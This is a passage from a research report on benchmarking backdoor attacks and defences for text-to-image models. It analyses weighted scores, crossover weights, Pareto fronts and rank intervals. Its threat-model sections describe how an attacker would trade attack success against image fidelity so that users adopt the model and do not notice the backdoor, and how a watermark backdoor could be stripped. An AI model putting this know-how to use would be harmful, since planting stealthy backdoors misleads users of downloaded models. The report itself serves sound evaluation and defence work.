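$$H = k\,S(f)\,A$$

where $k$ is a constant. A small change in both metrics changes the harm by

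$$dH = k\big[S(f)\,dA + A\,S'(f)\,df\big]$$

Here $S'(f)$ is the increase in adoption for each additional point of fidelity. Setting $dH$ to zero gives the rate at which the two metrics compensate for each other:

$$-\frac{dA}{df} = \frac{A\,S'(f)}{S(f)}$$

Suppose 80% of people would adopt the model, and each point of fidelity would raise this by two percentage points, so $S=0.8$ and $S'=0.02$. The table shows what a point of fidelity is worth at three success rates, and the weight $w$ in the formula for $Q$ that gives the same trade-off.

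| Attack success rate | Points of success that one point of fidelity is worth | Implied weight $w$ on success |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 2.25 | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 17% | 0.43 | 0.70 |

Higher fidelity attracts more users, and each user is worth more to the attacker when the backdoor works more often. With these adoption figures, a weight of 0.7 is right only for an attack that succeeds about 17% of the time.

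A fixed weight is therefore valid only for small changes. When adoption is 80% and the success rate is 40%, a point of fidelity is worth one point of success, so with a fixed weight, gaining 20 points of success would make up for losing 20 points of fidelity. But if adoption keeps falling by two percentage points for each point of fidelity lost, it drops to 40%, and the success rate would have to double to 80% to keep the harm the same.

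The threat model also affects how the evaluator should combine the metrics. If adoption is proportional to a power of fidelity, $f^m$, the harm is proportional to $f^m A$, which ranks attacks as a weighted geometric mean does. In the example, with a fidelity of 80, $m$ would be $80\times0.02/0.8=2$. Fidelity would then get two thirds of the weight and success one third. These weights would be the same for every attack, even though the exchange rate would vary.

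A sharp detection limit calls for a constraint. Suppose an auditor accepts only models with a clean accuracy of at least 80%. The attacker then gains nothing from raising accuracy further above 80%, or from attack success if accuracy is below 80%. No weight can express this, so the evaluator should remove the models that fail and rank the rest by attack success. In Lin's test, this would eliminate DB and put TPA first. The attacker's goals in Struppek's paper also have this form, since they require only that clean images don't get noticeably worse. If nobody knows exactly where the limit is, averaging over the plausible limits gives a smooth $S(f)$ again.

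So far, the harm has depended on a fixed number of triggered images, but users may notice the backdoor and stop. Let $d$ be the probability that a user notices each time the target appears. Among $n$ triggered images, the expected number of successes before the user stops is

$$\frac{1-(1-Ad)^n}{d}$$

With a single image, the expected number is $A$, so only the success rate matters. With 100 images and $d=0.1$, raising the success rate from 30% to 90% increases the expected number only from 9.5 to 10.0, because the more effective backdoor is also discovered sooner. Halving $d$ at a success rate of 30% increases the expected number from 9.5 to 15.6. Better preservation is probably the main way to lower $d$. An attacker who needs one picture should therefore put all the weight on success, while one who wants the backdoor to work for months should put most of it on preservation.

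The adoption and detection figures here are invented. An evaluator could estimate $S(f)$ with a conjoint study of which models people choose to download, and $d$ by showing people triggered images and recording when they become suspicious. Without such data, readers can still see from the derivation which assumptions a weight depends on and replace them with their own.

### Attackers, defenders and owners

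Someone choosing a defence needs different weights, which depend on how likely the model is to have a backdoor. Let $\pi$ be the probability that a downloaded model has one, $h$ the harm from each point of attack success that remains in a backdoored model, and $v$ the harm from losing one point of fidelity. Removing one point of attack success is then worth $\pi h/v$ points of fidelity. If $h$ is 50 times $v$ and one model in a hundred has a backdoor, it is worth half a point. If a warning about a particular model raises the probability to 50%, it is worth 25 points. The Defense Effectiveness Rating always weights the two equally, which in this example would be right only when $\pi$ is 2%.

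Some developers plant a backdoor in their own model as a watermark. They keep the trigger secret and use it to test any model they suspect is a copy. Suppose triggered prompts produce the backdoor's target in 60% of a copy's images but in only 1% of an unrelated model's. The owner tests 20 different triggered prompts and claims ownership if at least five of the 20 images show the target. If the images are independent, this test detects 99.97% of copies and falsely accuses about 1.4 unrelated models in a million. A success rate above 60% would barely improve detection, but if the target appeared in 10% of an unrelated model's images, the owner would falsely accuse 4.3% of such models.

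The owner therefore needs only a moderate success rate, provided the trigger very rarely works in other models. Preservation hardly matters, because only the owner generates triggered images. Clean-prompt fidelity matters more to the owner than to an attacker, because any loss affects paying customers. The watermark must also survive fine-tuning, since a thief has good reason to try it. Struppek and colleagues could leave fine-tuning out of their threat model because people usually use a downloaded text encoder unchanged.

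The object-replacement test doesn't measure how well a backdoor survives attempts to remove it, so no weighting of the test's metrics would reflect that. On Lin's figures, TI looks like the best choice for an owner, with a success rate of 88.7% and clean images almost identical to the original model's, but if the whole backdoor is in the vector for one token, a thief could remove it by replacing that vector.

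## How rankings by a weighted score go wrong, and what to report instead

Without data on adoption or detection, an evaluator can't derive a weight from a threat model. The evaluator can still find out how much the choice of weight matters by calculating the weights at which the top-ranked attack changes.

Take the object-replacement test by Lin and colleagues and score each attack on its success rate $a$, as judged by GPT-4o, and its preservation rate $p$:

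$$S = w\,a + (1-w)\,p$$

If attack 1 preserves more and attack 2 succeeds more often, they tie at the weight

$$w^* = \frac{p_1-p_2}{(p_1-p_2)+(a_2-a_1)}$$

EvilEdit scores 54.91 points higher than TI on preservation, and TI scores 27.60 points higher on attack success, so they tie when the weight on attack success is $54.91/82.51\approx0.665$. TI and TPA tie at 0.754. EvilEdit therefore leads at weights below 0.665, TI between 0.665 and 0.754, and TPA above 0.754. BadT2I and DB never lead, because EvilEdit beats both on attack success and preservation (own arithmetic).

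The table shows the scores at three round weights, with the highest in bold (own arithmetic).

| Attack | $w=0.6$ | $w=0.7$ | $w=0.8$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| EvilEdit | **70.8** | 68.3 | 65.9 |
| TI | 65.4 | **71.2** | 77.0 |
| TPA (Rickrolling) | 60.3 | 69.4 | **78.5** |
| BadT2I (object) | 57.1 | 52.9 | 48.7 |
| DB | 54.9 | 54.0 | 53.1 |

Few reviewers would object to any of these weights, yet a different attack ranks first under each one. An author who wanted TPA to rank first would only have to say that success is four times as important as preservation.

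### A different judge, and attacks that no weight selects

The weights at which the lead changes also depend on the judge and on the second metric in the score (own arithmetic).

| What the score combines | Leader as the weight on success rises |
|---|---|
| Success (GPT-4o) and preservation | EvilEdit, then TI from 0.665, then TPA from 0.754 |
| Success (ViT) and preservation | EvilEdit, then TPA from 0.578 |
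| Success (GPT-4o) and clean accuracy | TI, then TPA from 0.096 |
| Success (GPT-4o) and $100\,(1-\text{LPIPS})$ | TI, then TPA from 0.676 |

TI does not rank first at any weight when the score uses the ViT's success rates. At a weight of 0.578, where EvilEdit and TPA tie, TI trails both by about half a point.

TI is still on the Pareto front, the set of methods that no other method matches or beats on every metric while beating them on at least one. When the ViT is used to count successes, TPA succeeds more often than TI but preserves less, while the other three methods preserve more but succeed less often. DB is also on the front because its success rate measured with the ViT is higher than EvilEdit's. Yet no weight ranks either TI or DB first. Optimisation researchers call such methods unsupported Pareto points.

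To see why this happens, suppose a model behaved like TPA on 67% of triggered prompts and like EvilEdit on the rest. This mixture would succeed 76.3% of the time as measured by the ViT, the same as TI, and would preserve 31.6% of the requested content, compared with TI's 30.34%. At any weight, the mixture's score is an average of TPA's and EvilEdit's scores. Since the mixture scores higher than TI, at least one of those two attacks must too. The same argument rules out DB by a much larger margin, since a mixture of TPA and EvilEdit with DB's success rate would preserve 76.8%, compared with DB's 60.22% (own arithmetic).

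Nobody has built the mixture, so it gives an attacker no reason to reject TI. An attacker may also prefer a model that loses part of the scene every time to one that loses all of it two times in three. No weighted sum can reflect that preference, but ranking attacks by the lower of their two rates can. With the ViT's figures, that ranking puts DB first at 43.3, ahead of EvilEdit at 37.1.

How much these two cases matter depends on the data. TI's preservation is only 1.3 points below the mixture's, which is less than the sampling error if the test used 1,000 images. DB is on the front only when the ViT is the judge, and the ViT probably undercounts EvilEdit's cats in busy scenes. With GPT-4o as the judge, EvilEdit beats DB on both metrics.

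### Two meanings of fidelity, and a metric left out

A paper could describe its score as "half attack success, half clean-prompt fidelity" and mean either of the last two rows in the table above. TPA scores higher than TI (90.1 to 86.5) if fidelity is clean accuracy, but TI scores higher (94.1 to 89.7, own arithmetic) if fidelity is LPIPS, which measures whether clean images stay the same. TI's clean accuracy is only 0.86 points higher than TPA's, so even a small weight on attack success puts TPA ahead. TI's lead on LPIPS is 16.9 points, so TPA needs about two thirds of the weight to be on attack success to overtake it.

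The score from success and clean accuracy also leaves out preservation, so TPA scores 90.1 despite a preservation rate of 5.5%. If all three metrics are weighted equally, TPA falls from first to fourth with 61.9, and EvilEdit rises from third to first with 76.5 (own arithmetic).

A weighted score gives zero weight to any metric it leaves out, including properties that nobody measured. The object-replacement test has no false trigger rate, so a score computed from its columns does not distinguish a backdoor that fires on half of all prompts about dogs from one that fires only on the exact trigger, unless the false triggers lower clean accuracy.

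### Removing the attack in last place

Suppose the evaluator rescales all three metrics with min-max scaling and weights them equally. The second column of scores shows the same calculation without DB, the last-place attack (own arithmetic).

| Attack | All five attacks | Without DB |
|---|---:|---:|
| EvilEdit | 0.758 (first) | 0.456 (third) |
| TI | 0.723 (second) | 0.723 (first) |
| BadT2I (object) | 0.646 (third) | 0.567 (second) |
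| TPA (Rickrolling) | 0.645 (fourth) | 0.439 (fourth) |
| DB | 0.294 (fifth) | – |

Removing DB drops EvilEdit from first to third, although EvilEdit's own results are unchanged. DB's clean accuracy of 70.87% had set the bottom of the scale, so EvilEdit's 83.01% scored 0.91. Without DB, EvilEdit has the lowest clean accuracy of the remaining four, so the same 83.01% scores 0, even though the best value is only 1.26 points higher.

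Decision analysts call this rank reversal. It lets authors influence a ranking through their choice of baselines, without changing the weights. For example, including a badly configured DreamBooth attack would favor EvilEdit, and leaving it out would favor TI.

Fixing the ends of the scale in advance prevents rank reversal. If 0% counts as 0 and 100% as 1 on all three metrics, EvilEdit scores highest at 0.765, followed by BadT2I, TI, TPA and DB, and removing any of them leaves the order of the others unchanged (own arithmetic).

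Using a fixed scale doesn't help when the methods aren't comparable. AlphaNeural also lists BadT2I's style variant, which has a success rate of 91.3% and a preservation score of 90.68%. If it were ranked with the five object attacks, it would come first at any weight on success up to 0.939 (own calculation), even though it targets a style rather than an object.

Averages over many experiments also depend on what goes into them. As one example, Xu and colleagues cite a paper on TSBD, a defence for image classifiers. The paper's headline average flips if two of the underlying results are dropped or compared with a different reference model.

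### Rank intervals

A ranking gives each method one position, even if the scores are too close to separate. At a weight of 0.7, TI scores 71.2, TPA 69.4 and EvilEdit 68.3. If the test used 1,000 images per attack, TI's 1.8-point lead over TPA has a 95% margin of error of about 1.8 points, and TPA's 1.1-point lead over EvilEdit has a margin of 2.4. TI's 2.8-point lead over EvilEdit has a margin of 2.7, so it would be barely significant if it were the only comparison. These leads and margins are this report's own calculations.

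Five attacks make ten pairs, and testing ten pairs makes a false finding more likely than testing one. Xu's team handles this in its own rankings with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of findings that are false. With that procedure applied here, none of the differences between the top three attacks is significant. Each of the three therefore has a rank interval of 1 to 3, while DB and BadT2I each have an interval of 4 to 5 (own arithmetic).

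The crossover weights are also uncertain. EvilEdit and TI tie at a weight somewhere between 0.63 and 0.70, and TI and TPA tie somewhere between 0.70 and 0.81. These ranges nearly touch, so TI may lead over only a narrow range of weights. Both calculations treat an attack's errors in success and preservation as independent, which probably isn't exactly right because the same images determine both.

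Results for individual images would make this assumption unnecessary. The card on AlphaNeural lists GPT-4o's evaluation logs for each method among the downloadable files. With such logs, an evaluator can compute rank intervals by a method called the bootstrap:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts at random from the 1,000 in the test, with replacement, so that some prompts occur twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate every attack's success, preservation and composite score on that draw, and rank the attacks.
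3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Report the range of ranks that covers the middle 95% of the draws for each attack.

Using the same draw for all the attacks takes account of the fact that some prompts are hard for every attack.

This procedure measures only the variation between prompts. To include the variation between training runs, Xu and colleagues use a bootstrap that resamples complete runs, each covering everything from poisoning the data to applying the defences. That is feasible with small classifiers. For image generators, the reruns would take little compute with EvilEdit, which does no training, and much more with BadT2I.

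### Another base model

The weighted score of success and preservation ranks the attacks differently on Stable Diffusion 2.0 than on v1.5. On 2.0, BadT2I scores highest at weights below 0.257, EvilEdit from 0.257 to 0.386, TI from 0.386 to 0.785, and TPA above 0.785 (own calculation from the figures on AlphaNeural). At equal weights, TI ranks first on 2.0 but third on v1.5.

BadT2I leads when the score gives little weight to attack success and most of it to preservation. Its backdoor seldom activates on this model, and under those weights that failure raises its score.

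TI's lead is doubtful because of the suspected copying error in its row. EvilEdit's row may also contain an error, since the card lists 76.60 for both its clean accuracy and its preservation rate, though this could be a coincidence. The card has commands for downloading the result files from the project's repository, so anyone who wants to use these rows can check them against the logs first.

If TI is left out for this reason, EvilEdit and TPA tie at 0.686 on Stable Diffusion 2.0 and at 0.691 on v1.5. That agreement is reassuring if EvilEdit's figures are right, but it is only one comparison between two closely related models from 2022.

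The same treatment can also give very different results on similar classifiers. Xu and colleagues tested fine-tuning against the BadNets attack with the same fine-tuning settings in two set-ups. In BackdoorBench's set-up, where 10% of the training images carried the trigger, fine-tuning removed the backdoor in all 11 runs. In the team's own set-up, which had a slightly different network and 5% poisoned images, it succeeded in one of eight runs. The team doesn't compare absolute results across the two set-ups, and evaluators of image generators should be equally reluctant to average results over base models. Ranking the treatments separately for each model shows whether their order stays the same.

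### Unequal effort, and methods tuned to the score

A method's rank also depends on how much its settings were tuned. Authors usually spend weeks on their own method and run older ones with default settings, so part of the advantage they find may come from the number of attempts. Suppose an author tries 20 equally good settings, and chance gives each measured score a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of the 20 scores will be about 2.8 points too high on average (own arithmetic), while the score of a competing method run only once has no such bias. Choosing the settings on one set of prompts and testing on another removes this bias, but not the real benefit of having tried more settings.

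Benchmarks can cause the same inequality by accident, as BackdoorBench did with its undertrained models. Xu and colleagues found that the attacks' original code trained for 600 to 1,000 passes, long enough for the learning rate to fall. BackdoorBench cut training to 100 passes but kept the old learning-rate schedule.

The accuracy lost to a defence also depends on how much clean data the defender has. Fine-pruning lowered a never-poisoned classifier's accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean training data and by 0.28 points with all of it. Two papers that test this defence with different amounts of data could report very different accuracy losses, and readers would not know why unless both state the amount.

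Some methods also benefit from being tuned on the test set. ANP, a defence that masks suspicious neurons, needs a threshold, and BackdoorBench chooses it using attack success on the test set. A real defender can't do this without knowing the trigger. When Xu's team used a rule that doesn't depend on attack success, the accuracy loss ANP caused in a never-poisoned model rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

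Once a score is widely used, developers will design methods to raise it. This is harmless as long as a higher score means a better attack or defence, but every score has gaps. In the object-replacement test, GPT-4o doesn't check whether the dog has gone, so an attack that only added a small cat to the original picture could get nearly full marks on success and preservation and rank first at almost any weight. A further question could close this gap, but developers might find others, so a benchmark should change its prompts and judges from time to time and keep some of them private.

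### Separate columns and Pareto fronts

The simplest alternative is to print the metrics in separate columns, as Lin and colleagues do. Readers can then apply their own priorities, and nobody has to defend a weight. However, the table doesn't rank the methods overall. Readers who want a ranking often count the columns in which each method has the best value, which gives every metric equal weight. Authors can also focus their abstract on whichever column favours their method.

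A Pareto front excludes a method only if another is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one, so it needs no weights and no common scale. With GPT-4o as the judge, the front for success and preservation contains EvilEdit, TI and TPA. An attacker who cares about only these two metrics has no reason to choose BadT2I or DB.

The front becomes less useful with each added metric. Adding clean accuracy puts BadT2I back on the front because its clean accuracy is 0.93 points higher than EvilEdit's, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding the ViT's success rate also puts DB back, so the front then includes all five attacks.

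Adding metrics tends to put more methods on the Pareto front. If 20 methods have unrelated scores, on average about 3.6 of them will be on the front with two metrics, 7.3 with three and 14.2 with five (own arithmetic). An evaluator should therefore choose one metric for each property that matters. Ignoring differences smaller than the sampling error also helps, because it prevents a method from staying on the front by a fraction of a point.

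Being on the Pareto front is weak evidence that an attack is good. TPA would stay on it even if its preservation rate were zero, because no other attack has a higher success rate.

### Success at a fixed fidelity limit

The evaluator can also set a minimum for one metric and rank the methods that meet it by another. The table uses this approach, with a minimum for preservation.

| Minimum preservation | Highest success, GPT-4o | Highest success, ViT |
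|---:|---|---|
| None | TPA, 96.8% | TPA, 95.4% |
| 20% | TI, 88.7% | TI, 76.3% |
| 50% | EvilEdit, 61.1% | DB, 43.3% |
| 70% | EvilEdit, 61.1% | EvilEdit, 37.1% |

Unlike a weighted sum, a limit can select an unsupported Pareto point, as it does here for TI and DB with the ViT. A limit is also easier to discuss than a weight. Hardly anyone has an intuition about a weight of 0.7, but people can look at images that preserve half of the requested content and say whether that is enough.

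The main drawback of a limit is its sharp cutoff. TI preserves 30.34%, so it ranks first with a limit of 30% and is excluded with a limit of 31%. With 1,000 images, its preservation rate has a margin of error of nearly three points, so chance could decide whether it passes. One remedy is to require the lower end of the confidence interval to pass the limit. Reporting the winner for several limits, as in the table, shows how much the result depends on the limit. A limit also gives no credit for exceeding it, which is wrong for a user who becomes a little more suspicious with every missing detail.

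Comparisons of defences also need such a limit. If the only requirement is that attack success falls below 5%, a defence can meet it by destroying the model, as Xu and colleagues point out. They call for a minimum level of utility as well. In their tests, the defence ABL destroyed 41 of the 50 never-poisoned classifiers they gave it.

### Trade-off curves

Most attacks have a setting that makes the backdoor stronger or weaker, such as the coefficient $\beta$ in Rickrolling's training loss. A benchmark that runs each attack at only one setting may compare one attack at its strongest with another at its weakest. If the evaluator runs each attack at several settings, the results form a curve of success against preservation or clean-prompt fidelity. The evaluator can then compare how often the attacks succeed at the same fidelity, whatever defaults their developers chose.

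Curves give the most information of these formats but take the most work. Testing five attacks at six settings, with three training runs each, requires 90 models. At 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean images per model, that is 180,000 images to generate and judge. Some attacks also have no natural strength setting to vary, or have one that does nothing over most of its range and then breaks the model, as $\beta$ did in the tests by Struppek and colleagues.

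Two curves can also cross, so that one attack is better at high fidelity and the other at low fidelity. Some authors then report the area under each curve. This brings back a hidden weighting, because the area weights every fidelity level equally, including levels that no user would accept. Comparing the curves at two or three relevant fidelity levels avoids this.

### Sweeping over all the weights

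The evaluator can report how often each method comes first across many possible weights instead of choosing one set. Finnish operations researchers developed this idea in the 1990s as stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA). The evaluator draws many random sets of weights, and if possible also draws the metric values from their confidence intervals, then ranks the methods each time. A method's acceptability for first place is the share of draws in which it comes first. The average weights in those draws describe the kind of user who would choose it.

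With two metrics and fixed metric values, the crossover weights determine the ranking at any weight. The table shows the results for success and preservation, as judged by GPT-4o, under three ways of sampling the weight on success (own arithmetic).

| How the evaluator draws the weight | EvilEdit first | TI first | TPA first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Evenly from 0 to 1, raw percentages | 66.5% | 8.9% | 24.6% |
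| Evenly from 0 to 1, after min-max rescaling | 58.5% | 10.0% | 31.5% |
| Evenly from 0.6 to 0.8, raw percentages | 32.7% | 44.3% | 23.0% |

Drawing weights evenly from the full range treats a weight of 0.01 as just as reasonable as one of 0.5. If most people agree that the weight should lie between 0.6 and 0.8, TI comes first most often within that range, although it leads in less than a tenth of the full range. The scale also affects the share of weights at which each attack leads. EvilEdit's acceptability of 66.5% therefore doesn't mean that it has a 66.5% chance of being the best attack.

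With clean accuracy as a third metric and all combinations of weights equally likely, EvilEdit comes first in 64.3% of cases, TPA in 22.2%, TI in 12.7%, BadT2I in 0.8% and DB in none (own arithmetic). DB's zero is the most dependable figure, because drawing the weights differently could not raise it. A sweep over the weights shows which methods a weighted sum would never choose and how wide a range of weights favours each of the others. But it will never select an unsupported Pareto point. With the ViT, DB would also come first in no cases, even though it is the best choice there for anyone who requires 50% preservation.

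### Weights registered in advance

An author can also publish the weights before running the experiments, which prevents them from trying 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and keeping the one that gives the ranking they want. This takes almost no effort, but the published plan also has to include the judge, the prompts, the scales, the list of methods and the rule for combining the metrics, since changing any of these can change which method ranks first.

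Registration does not show that the weights are sensible. It is also less convincing when the competing methods' results are already public, because the author can then choose the weight that best suits the new method's expected strengths. Xu and colleagues registered the swapped versions of their learning-rate experiment in a dated file, and they acknowledge that they already knew the unswapped results. They hosted the file themselves, so its date is weaker evidence than a time stamp from an independent registry. But they also report that some registered predictions failed, and readers could not have known this without the registration.

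### The case for a single score

A table with nine columns is not always enough to make a decision. A company with the budget to defend against only one attack must choose which one, and software that searches hundreds of settings for a defence needs a single number to maximise.

People who choose from separate columns also use weights, but leave them unstated. Someone who picks EvilEdit over TPA for its better preservation acts as if success had a weight below 0.691. Readers of the same table may apply different weights, and the same reader may apply a different one later. A published formula at least lets others see the trade-off, object to it and recalculate the result. It also makes it harder for authors to emphasize attack success in one paper and preservation in the next, depending on where their method does well.

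This is a good argument for using a composite score to make and explain a particular decision, but a much weaker one for using it in a general leaderboard, whose readers include attackers, defenders and owners of watermarked models. For a particular decision, the formula should follow from what the decision-maker stands to gain or lose, with limits on any measure where good results on the others can't make up for a poor one. A leaderboard could let readers set the weights and show how the order changes as they do.

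### A reporting checklist

- **Set-up:** Name the kind of target, the base model, the sampler and the judge. Report every metric for the unattacked model too.
- **Separate results:** Give success, preservation, clean-prompt fidelity and false activation their own columns. Add the share of images that show both the target and the requested scene.
- **Uncertainty:** State the number of prompts, images and training runs, and give intervals for the values and the ranks.
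- **Effort:** State how many settings each method got to try, how much data it had, and which prompts decided the final choice.
- **Limits:** When ranking by one metric, state the minimum for the others and show the winner at several limits.
- **Composite score, if there is one:** Publish the formula, the ends of each scale, the weights and the reason for them. Translate the weights into raw units, such as points of success per point of clean accuracy.
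- **Stability:** Give the weights at which the leader changes. Repeat the ranking with another judge, with another base model and with each method left out in turn.
- **Timing:** Say whether the weights were fixed before or after the results were known.
- **Data:** Release the judge's verdict on every image, so that readers can apply other weights and limits.
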